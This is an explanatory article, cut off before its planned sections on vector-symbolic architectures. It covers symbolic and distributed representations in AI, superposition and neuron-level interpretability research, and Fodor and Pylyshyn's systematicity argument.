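# Symbolic and distributed representations of concepts in AI, and what vector-symbolic architectures offer

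## What symbols and distributed representations are

In artificial intelligence, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something else, such as an animal, a number or the subject of a sentence. Researchers have built representations in two main ways. A program in the symbolic tradition holds the concept "cat" as a symbol, a discrete token that rules can copy, compare and combine by its form alone. A neural network usually holds it as a distributed representation, a pattern of numbers over many units, each of which also takes part in the patterns for many other concepts.

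Symbolic programs were the main approach in the early decades of AI, but today's strongest systems, including large language models, are neural networks. Researchers still disagree about why neural networks do so well at logic, code and grammar, which people had long described with symbols. The answer bears on whether anyone can look inside such a system, find its concepts and change them.

### When a state represents something

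*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions on which theories of representation have largely converged. A state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses that information, so that changing the state would change the system's behaviour in an intelligible way. For example, a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". If a pattern inside the model differs between singular and plural subjects, it meets the first condition, but that alone does not make it a representation. If researchers erase the difference and the model starts getting its verbs wrong, the pattern also meets the second condition.

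A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a neural state in a frog that is triggered by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state meant whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. The usual solution is to say that the state's meaning depends on its function. Evolution favoured the state because it helped frogs deal with flies, so the state is wrong when a bee triggers it. For a neural network, training takes the place of evolution, though philosophers disagree about whether training on text can give a state the function of tracking the world that the text describes.

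### Symbols and rules

Suppose a program's memory holds two expressions:

(chimpanzee is-a ape)
(ape is-a mammal)

The program also has one rule, which adds (X is-a Z) wherever memory holds (X is-a Y) and (Y is-a Z). To apply it, the program checks whether the last token of one expression matches the first token of another. Here both are "ape", so it writes (chimpanzee is-a mammal). The rule works on symbols by form alone, meaning that it doesn't use what "ape" refers to. If "blicket" replaced "ape" in both expressions, the program would reach the same conclusion by the same steps.

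The order of symbols in an expression matters. For example, (ape is-a mammal) and (mammal is-a ape) contain the same three symbols but lead to different conclusions. An arrangement of symbols in which position matters is called a symbol structure. Sentences, formulas and trees are all symbol structures.

The classic account comes from Newell and Simon's 1975 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They define symbols as physical patterns, and a symbol structure as a number of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains such structures, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. This is close to the use condition above. What a symbol designates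 is arbitrary, so nothing in the token "chimpanzee" makes it more like "gorilla" than like "teapot".

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They proposed this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

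### Activation vectors and how to compare them

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has an activation, which is a number. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, then passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network produces suitable outputs for its inputs. The list of activations over a group of units is an activation vector, such as [0.2, −1.1, 0.7] for three units. Real networks have vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, and one can picture each vector as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

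The simplest way to compare two vectors is the dot product: multiply the entries in matching positions and add up the results.

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

A long vector can have a large dot product with another vector merely because it is long, a bias that Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out. Dividing by both lengths removes it and gives the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

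Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

This measure matters because a unit's weighted sum is itself a dot product of the incoming activation vector and the unit's weights. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction therefore tend to have similar effects on what comes next in the network.

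### Three animals, encoded twice

The table gives two codes for the same three animals. In the first, each animal has its own unit. In the second, six units stand for properties: a backbone, hair, hands, habitual tool use, gills and egg-laying.

| Animal | One unit per animal | Shared properties |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0] |
| Gorilla | [0, 1, 0] | [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0] |
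| Trout | [0, 0, 1] | [1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1] |

The first code is a local representation, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call the most straightforward scheme. It is easy to build and read, but the vectors for any two different animals have a dot product of 0, so the chimpanzee is no more similar to the gorilla than to the trout. Krishna (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, shows the same problem with words. Someone who searches the web for "Seattle motel" would also like pages about a "Seattle hotel", but with one unit per word, the vectors for "motel" and "hotel" are orthogonal. The vectors are also long, since a vocabulary of 500,000 words needs vectors with 500,000 entries.

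Encoding shared properties changes the similarities. The chimpanzee and the gorilla have three active units in common, so their cosine similarity is 3 / (2 × √3), or about 0.87. The gorilla and the trout share only a backbone, so their similarity is 1/3, or about 0.33. The similarity between the chimpanzee and the trout is about 0.29. The code already contains the resemblance between chimpanzees and gorillas, so nobody had to state it separately.

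This kind of similarity affects what a network does with a new fact. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. We can put numbers on their example by adding an output unit for "likes onions", with all its incoming weights at zero, and training it until the chimpanzee vector produces an output of 1. Under the local code, only the weight from the chimpanzee unit changes, and the output for gorillas stays at 0. Under the shared code, a common learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the activity coming through it, so the chimpanzee's four active units get a weight of 0.25 each. The gorilla vector now produces 0.75 without any training on gorillas, which is roughly what most people would guess. The trout vector also produces 0.25, which is less desirable. Hinton and colleagues say both effects result from the same overlap, and that people call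 the effect generalisation when it helps and interference when it does harm.

The toy code makes distributed representation look simpler than it is. The code is distributed for animals but local for properties, since one unit stands for "has hair" and nothing else. In a trained network, nobody assigns meanings to the units. A property may itself be a pattern over many units, and a network can store more properties than its vectors have dimensions, with some interference between them, which researchers call superposition.

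### Vectors in a transformer

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains in detail. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, commonly 12 to 96 or more. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, which produces one new vector per token per layer. A ten-token sentence in a 12-layer model therefore yields 120 vectors, plus the ten initial ones.

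A mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. For each token, a layer takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from that token and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the token's own vector. To set the weights, the layer computes a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each token in the sum. The larger the dot product of a key with the query, the more that key's token contributes. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", and "it" could refer to either noun. The layer gives the most weight to "chicken" and "road", so the vector for "it" gains information about both. After a few layers, the vector at each position reflects much of the preceding text as well as the token itself.

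### Roles and fillers

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but describe different events. To talk about the difference, researchers in both traditions split a structure into roles and fillers. A role is a position, and a filler is the element that occupies it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat "cats chase dogs" as the filler "cats" in the role of subject, "chase" in the role of verb and "dogs" in the role of object. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers 3 and 7 occupy the roles of numerator and denominator. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, split the sequence 2, 1, 7 into 2 in first place, 1 in second and 7 in third.

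There is often more than one way to choose the roles. The 7 is third from the left and also first from the right, and a system that processes the list might rely on either fact or both. So a researcher's choice of roles for a network is a hypothesis about that network, and it can be wrong even if it describes the list correctly.

A symbol structure needs almost nothing extra to represent roles, because a token's position in an expression is its role. A plain sum of word vectors loses this information, since the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" add up to the same total in any order. A network therefore needs another way to tie each filler to its role, which is called binding.

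### Parts, behaviour and readability

Arguments about symbols and networks often treat three questions as one: what the parts of a system are, what best describes its behaviour, and what people can read in it. The answers can differ greatly even for a single network. In a small experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q, and all ten correctly reversed every list in a test set of unseen lists. The network's parts are units with continuous activations, and it encodes the whole list in one activation vector before it produces any output. Its behaviour on the test lists perfectly fits the symbolic rule of writing the letters in the opposite order. A person who looks at the vector sees a row of decimals with no letters in it.

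A system's behaviour is not enough to establish what parts it has. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. A system that reasons in line with logic may use inference rules, or it may use some other mechanism that approximates logic very well. In the second case, logic describes the problem but reveals little about the procedure. Griffiths and colleagues lean towards this second account for both modern networks and human minds.

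The same issue comes up with recent mathematics. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay, discusses a general-purpose language model that found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. The essay grants that the model probably wrote equations, and perhaps programs, but classes these as external tools and argues that the intelligence behind the result was not a classical symbol system. That may be true, but a correct counterexample can't establish it alone, because a claim about the model's parts needs evidence from inside the model.

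A vector can have a perfectly regular structure that people can't see. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of letters. Let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3, so that the pair CA is [3, 1], which anyone can read. Now replace each pair [x, y] with [1.3x − 0.7y + 0.4, 0.5x + 1.1y − 2], where the constants are arbitrary. CA becomes [3.6, 0.6] and CB becomes [2.9, 1.7], and the letters are no longer recognizable. Yet changing the second letter from A to B still changes the vector by the same amount, [−0.7, 1.1], whatever the first letter is. A network can undo this scrambling with one layer of weights, so the next layer can still use a vector that people can't read.

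Readable parts also don't guarantee that anyone understands the whole. Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that people who wire up a local network by hand, with a label on every unit, can easily think they understand its behaviour. If that behaviour really depends on the pattern of influences among all the units, they wrote, this understanding "can often be illusory".

*Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) describes symbolic AI as difficult to scale and neural networks, with their continuous values, as lacking clear boundaries between concepts. Vector-symbolic architectures, also called hyperdimensional computing, are meant to combine the two traditions. They give each symbol its own long vector and build symbol structures from these vectors with a few algebraic operations.

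## One unit per concept or a pattern over many

The number of units a code needs hardly matters for three animals, but a system with a hundred thousand concepts can run out of units. To compare the capacity of codes, suppose there are n units, each either on (1) or off (0).

In a local code, each item turns on one unit of its own, so n units hold n items. In a sparse code, each item turns on a small number k of the units, so the code holds as many items as there are ways to choose k units out of n, which is n! / (k! (n − k)!). A dense code uses every pattern of on and off, so it holds 2ⁿ items.

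| Code | Items with 20 units | Items with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 20 | 100 |
| Sparse, 2 units on | 190 | 4,950 |
| Sparse, 5 units on | 15,504 | 75,287,520 |
| Dense | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

These figures assume the code represents one item at a time. A local code can also represent any set of its items at once, because several units can be on together, but a dense code can't. If 0011 stands for a green square and 0101 for a red circle, turning on the units for both gives 0111, which already stands for a third thing.

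### Similarity, damage and the localist reply

In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued for distributed codes on the grounds of similarity and tolerance of damage, as well as capacity. The example of chimpanzees and onions, which illustrated similarity, can also illustrate tolerance of damage. Four units with a weight of 0.25 each gave chimpanzees an output of 1, so if one of those units fails, the output drops to 0.75. Under the local code, losing the chimpanzee unit reduces the output to 0 and erases everything else the network had learned about chimpanzees.

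Overlapping patterns tolerate damage only if they differ in many units. In the six-unit animal code, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas differ only in the unit for tool use, so losing that unit makes them identical. Two random on-off patterns over 1,000 units differ in about 500 of them, and losing 50 units at random still leaves about 475 differences.

Localists, who defend local codes, think nobody holds the model this argument criticizes. In *Connectionist Modelling in Psychology: A Localist Manifesto* (2000), the psychologist Mike Page describes a localist network as one that has local units somewhere and can have distributed patterns elsewhere. For example, a chimpanzee unit can sit above a layer that represents shared properties. If the unit's activation is the cosine similarity between the input and the chimpanzee pattern, a gorilla activates it at 0.87, so whatever the network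 associates with chimpanzees partly applies to gorillas too. Spare copies of the unit would protect against damage.

Jeffrey Bowers, in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009), added evidence from brains, where some neurons respond to very few of the things they are tested on. A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that stands for one's grandmother and nothing else. The best-known candidate is a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, count it as evidence for distributed representation, since it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Bowers would not accept that inference, because a unit can respond to things it doesn't stand for. In a local model of reading, for example, the unit for "dog" also responds a little to "dot".

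The localist reply works for similarity and probably for damage, but it is weaker on capacity because every new item still needs its own unit.

### Composition and superposition

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) that "distributed" covers two different things. He borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which units represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. A code with one unit for each colour and each shape needs eight, and a green square turns on "green" and "square". Olah calls this composition. A dense code needs only four units, since four on/off units can form 2⁴ = 16 patterns. He calls this maximal superposition.

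These codes differ in more than the number of units, which ranges from sixteen down to four. Composition also changes what the units stand for, with separate units for "green" and "square" instead of one for "green square". Whatever the next layer learns about green then applies to every green shape, including those absent from the training data. The four-unit code loses this benefit, because its patterns for a green square and a green circle may have nothing in common. Distributed codes have a reputation for both generalisation and high capacity, but Olah argues that the two come from different strategies that compete for the same space.

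The number of features a layer can represent depends on how many combinations of them can occur. A layer of m on-off units has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ combinations and each needs its own state, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same m units can represent 2ᵐ features. Most real cases lie between these extremes. If there are 1,000 features and at most five apply to any one input, there are about 8.3 × 10¹² combinations, which 43 units have enough states to represent. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units and still let them combine, provided that most combinations never occur.

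Composition can make a scene with two objects ambiguous. A red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four units as a blue circle beside a red square, so the code needs some way to bind each colour to its shape. The sixteen-unit local code doesn't have this problem.

### How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

In a trained network, activations are graded, and a feature is usually a direction in the vector space instead of a single unit. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. For n directions, the largest overlap (the absolute cosine similarity of the closest pair) can't be smaller than

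√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

which mathematicians call the Welch bound. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it comes to 0.03. A network could in principle store ten times as many features as it has dimensions, with only slight overlap between any two.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate what overlap does with three colours in two dimensions:

red = (1, 0)
green = (−1/2, √3/2)
blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

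The dot product of the stored vector with a colour's direction gives the reading for that colour. If only red is present, the readings for red, green and blue are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU, a common neural network function that replaces negative numbers with 0, removes them and leaves exactly the right answer. If red and green are both present, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU returns the right colours at half strength. If all three are equally present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), which also represents black, so no decoder can tell white from black. The scheme depends on sparse activity, meaning that few features are present at once.

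With thousands of features, interference can be positive or negative, and a ReLU can't remove all of it. For random directions in d dimensions, with k features present at strength 1, the interference on each reading is typically about √(k/d). In 1,000 dimensions, 10 present features cause interference of about 0.1 against a signal of 1, which a threshold can separate. With 250 present, the interference is about 0.5, and many absent features will look present.

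The readings fail if too many features are present at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on that number for a model with on-off features, this kind of readout, and a constant that suppresses weak readings. If the features present are a random selection, the readout identifies them with high probability for up to on the order of d / log n features. If it has to work for every possible selection, the limit falls to the order of √d, even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible. For d = 1,000 neurons and n = 100,000 features, leaving out constant factors, those limits are about 87 and 32.

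Recovering a feature depends as much on the decoder as on the directions used to store it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, two on-off features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder reads a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2, and fails only when both are present. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, the ReLU decoder explains about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. So a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

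Shi and colleagues report that reading back any k present features with one fixed linear map requires a width that grows roughly with k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width that grows roughly with k. Computing with the features requires even more width. For certain families of tasks that combine pairs of features with AND, storing a million answers takes on the order of log(1,000,000) dimensions, but a fixed-depth network that can compute any task in the family needs thousands of neurons.

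### From toy models to language models

The idea that trained networks do this gained acceptance in 2022, when a team at Anthropic trained tiny networks to pass sparse features through a narrow layer. As Shi and colleagues recount, the networks gave some features a dimension each, dropped others, and arranged the rest in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. The researchers could check every feature because they had chosen the features themselves, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model.

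The evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. The largest one had about 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. This sparsity fits superposition well, but some of it comes from the autoencoder's training, which penalises activity. About 65% of the directions also stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens.

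If superposition is common, comparing networks neuron by neuron can mislead. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two networks that compress the same n features into m neurons by unrelated random maps. It shows that standard similarity scores are close to m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the score is about 0.1, although the networks represent the same features. In the paper's simulations, a pair that shared only some features could score higher than a more compressed pair that shared all of them.

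Polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years such neurons were the main everyday evidence for superposition, but Shi and colleagues point out that they can arise without it. If two features each have their own neuron and the feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and don't interfere.

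### The 2026 case for single neurons

Each transformer layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units are called neurons here. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's vector. Interpretability researchers had largely stopped studying individual neurons, but several groups returned to them in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the directions from sparse autoencoders.

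Nick Cammarata made the boldest version of this argument in October. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the company Goodfire examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

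Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to growth during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains one odd neuron well, but it also shows how broadly "one job" can be interpreted. Cammarata says the percentages depend on where one sets the cutoff, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Predicting when a neuron activates is a stricter test than giving it a label. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description alone, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so another result is more informative. When they switched a neuron off and replaced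 its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, this recovered 73% of the recoverable damage. They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Even so, they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in text about the Gospel writer and also in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron looks polysemantic. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is close to Bowers's point about "dog" and "dot", and examining what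 neurons add to the output provides a way to test it.

The result about weak activations came from one model. Within weeks, one reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on added loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is interpretable, the full list for a single token is far too long for a person to read.

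testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, turns to the reasons for studying networks at all, which include anticipating harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations. There is also an older worry about the methods. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence, and the switching-off experiments carry more weight when they beat a random baseline.

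### What clean neurons would mean for symbols

If Cammarata's 90% holds up, it would undercut a common view of neural networks, which Arora and colleagues trace to Paul Smolensky in 1986, that concepts need not line up with individual units. It would not make the networks local, because a concept could still be spread over many neurons that each have one job. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. This is Olah's composition, a pattern over many units that each mean something, much like the animal code with its units for hair and gills.

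Even if each neuron represented a single concept, some superposition would remain. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all, and each neuron adds its output to a vector with only 4,096 entries, so those outputs can't all be at right angles to one another.

Even a neuron with a clear label doesn't do everything a symbol does. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, a little like a token copied to a new place. But a symbol also has to work in different roles. A neuron whose output means "John" adds the same vector, stronger or weaker, whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John, so another part of the network has to represent the difference between those two thoughts.

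## The argument that thought needs symbols

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based the best-known argument against connectionism on this observation. Connectionism is the view that the mind works like a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view that thinking consists of operations on symbol structures, and Fodor called this inner symbol system the language of thought.

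Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks represent things, and that the brain may well be a network of neurons. They disputed whether a network's representations have parts that are themselves representations. The inference from "A & B" to "A" shows the difference. A classical machine makes it by writing P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P & Q appears there. The token "A & B" physically contains the token "A", and the same rule works for "C & D" or any longer expression of that form. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's connectionist machine, one node stands for "A & B", another stands for "A", and activity spreads from the first to the second. The "A" in "A & B" is part of the first node's label, not of the node itself, and swapping all the labels would not change how the machine runs.

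Their argument has four premises:

1. Thought is productive, meaning that there is no limit in principle to how many different thoughts a person can have. It is also systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others built from the same concepts.
2. This is a law and no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it holds.
3. Representations with reusable parts, together with rules that depend on how the parts are arranged, explain it, and nobody has another explanation.
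4. A network either lacks such representations, and leaves the law unexplained, or has them, and merely implements a symbol system.

If all four claims are true, networks at best describe the hardware that a symbol system runs on, so they are not an alternative to the classical view.

### Is thought productive and systematic?

Nobody will ever think infinitely many thoughts, so productivity is an idealisation. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the leading connectionists of the time, rejected it. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but very hard to understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that limited memory causes the difficulty. People often do better with more time or a pencil and paper, and some heavily nested sentences are easy, like the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. They added that a classical machine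 can get more tape without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its wiring. But since connectionists wouldn't accept the idealisation, Fodor and Pylyshyn set productivity aside and relied on systematicity, which doesn't require infinite abilities.

To explain systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book user may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that thought and inference don't either. For example, anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying he went with one other person, and from one saying he went with three others, can also infer it from one saying he went with two. The claim is about what people are able to think,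 so it allows that someone may be sure that John loves Mary and never have wondered whether Mary loves John.

Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, separates two parts of the systematicity claim. The first is that a person couldn't think that John loves Mary without being able to think that Mary loves John. The second is that both thoughts are about the same people and the same relation. In principle, abilities could depend on each other without having related content. In some strange mind, the ability to think that John loves Mary might depend on the ability to think that the cat is on the mat. A theory therefore has to explain why the abilities that depend on each other are also the ones with related content.

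Connectionists reply that critics overstate how systematic people are. Andrew Lampinen makes this case in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. Adults who are taught something new in an experiment follow the systematic generalisation in perhaps only 70–90% of their responses. In an experiment from Lampinen's doctoral work, people studied examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then scored near chance on questions about the general rules. Even professional mathematicians publish faulty proofs. Lampinen concludes that manipulating symbols is a skill people learn with effort, partly by practising with external symbols such as written equations, and never perfect.

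The group theory result is weak evidence against the claim about John and Mary, because failing to work out a rule is different from being unable to think a thought. The 70–90% figure is more relevant, but it still leaves a great deal of systematicity to explain. Fodor thought that even a little systematicity would cause trouble for theories that predict none, and Aizawa therefore restates the challenge as explaining why thought is as systematic as it is. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already allowed for some exceptions, such as idioms, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kick the bucket". In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) still maintains that thought is systematic when the notion is properly spelled out, and that connectionists have to meet the challenge.

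### Is it a law?

A mind that could think exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts is conceivable, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say that no such minds exist and that this can't be luck. If a connectionist stipulates that every network with a node for "John loves Mary" also has one for "Mary loves John", they say, the connectionist must also describe a mechanism that enforces the rule. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued more precisely in 1990 that an engineer can wire a network to represent aRb ("a stands in relation R to b") if and only if it represents bRa, but can equally well pair aRb with an unrelated thought, zSq. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes their verdict that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks.

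Some philosophers think the systematicity of thought needs no explanation because it is part of what it means to have thoughts. Gareth Evans held that nobody counts as thinking that John is happy unless they could also think that John is tall, or has any other property they have a concept of. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, responds by imagining "pseudothoughts", which are exactly like thoughts except that they lack the systematic connections. Even if Evans is right and pseudothoughts don't count as thoughts, a theory still has to explain why people always have thoughts rather than pseudothoughts.

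Evolution might provide the mechanism. Suppose an insect can represent only warm food, cold food, warm water and cold water. It could have four inborn nodes, one for each, because natural selection favoured insects with all four. Lormand accepts this for insects but not for people, whose thoughts are too numerous and vary too much from person to person for evolution to have installed them one at a time.

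Antoni Gomila, David Travieso and Lorena Lobo propose that thought gets its systematicity from language. Aizawa objects that speakers can understand an enormous number of new sentences, and that it is hard to see how they could think the corresponding thoughts if thoughts had no parts of their own. The proposal fits language models fairly well because the text they train on is already systematic, but it doesn't explain what happens inside a model when it processes a new sentence.

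### Do parts explain it?

The classical explanation is easy to see in a small grammar that Phillips (2007), in a review of Kenneth Aizawa's book *The Systematicity Arguments*, uses:

Sentence → Subject loves Object
Subject → John or Mary
Object → John or Mary

The same rule and the same words produce both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so anyone who lost the word "loves" would lose both sentences. Aizawa contrasts this with a mind that has four unstructured symbols, ◆, ♥, ♣ and ♠, one for each thought about who loves whom. Losing ♥ would have no effect on ♣, because the two symbols share no parts.

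However, a grammar can have parts and still be unsystematic. Suppose we change two lines:

Subject → John
Object → Mary

A machine that runs this grammar is as classical as before, but it can produce only "John loves Mary". According to Phillips, Aizawa's book concludes for this kind of reason that neither side explains systematicity. Each side needs an ad hoc assumption, one whose only support is that it gives the right result. The book's example of a better explanation comes from astronomy. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's followers added extra circles to account for this, but if the Earth and the other planets orbit the Sun, the effect follows without any addition.

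Fodor and Pylyshyn partly answered this by noting that subjects and objects in English are both noun phrases, so a phrase that can fill one position can generally fill the other. They also cited evidence that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently in the two positions. This is an independent reason to prefer the balanced grammar as an account of English, but that grammar doesn't follow from the classical architecture, which could run the lopsided one just as well.

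Robert Hadley noticed the same symmetry between the two theories but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that both explain systematicity, because it follows necessarily from each theory once its extra assumption is added. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that this isn't enough if the assumptions are arbitrary. Matthews (1994), in *Three-concept monte*, faults the standard of explanation, because Fodor and his colleagues accept only the kind of account that classical models can give.

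If Aizawa is right, the argument can only show which theory needs fewer extra assumptions, not that thought needs symbols. The classical theory still needs fewer than a network with one node per thought, because one assumption about noun phrases covers every pair of names, while the network needs a separate assumption for each pair of thoughts.

One can also accept that thoughts have structure without accepting inner symbols. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, takes this option from Evans, who explained the structure of thoughts in terms of a thinker's abilities. Someone who thinks that John is happy and then that Harry is happy uses the same ability twice, the ability that comes with having the concept of happiness. It doesn't follow that a token for "happy" appears in the head both times. A classicist could ask what makes it the same ability on both occasions. If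 the answer is a reusable inner state, that state starts to look like a symbol, and the dispute is then about what counts as a part.

### What counts as a part?

Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed their argument at networks in which each thought has its own node, and said in a footnote that nothing changes if each node is a cluster of units. Lormand agrees with their conclusion but rejects this step. Distributed patterns usually overlap, he argues, whereas a network could have one thought's cluster without another's only if the clusters were separate. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are two patterns over the same units, a network with the units for one also has the units for the other, but something must still ensure that it can produce both patterns.

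In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways to build a complex representation. One is concatenation, as in writing, where the word "Mary" is physically present in "John loves Mary". The other uses one procedure to build the whole from its parts and another to recover them, and the whole doesn't have to contain the parts. The scrambled letter pairs described earlier work this way. The vector for CA, [3.6, 0.6], contains neither letter, but a fixed calculation recovers both. Van Gelder's examples included Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which bind fillers to roles by multiplication. Fodor and McLaughlin denied that the parts of a tensor product are real.

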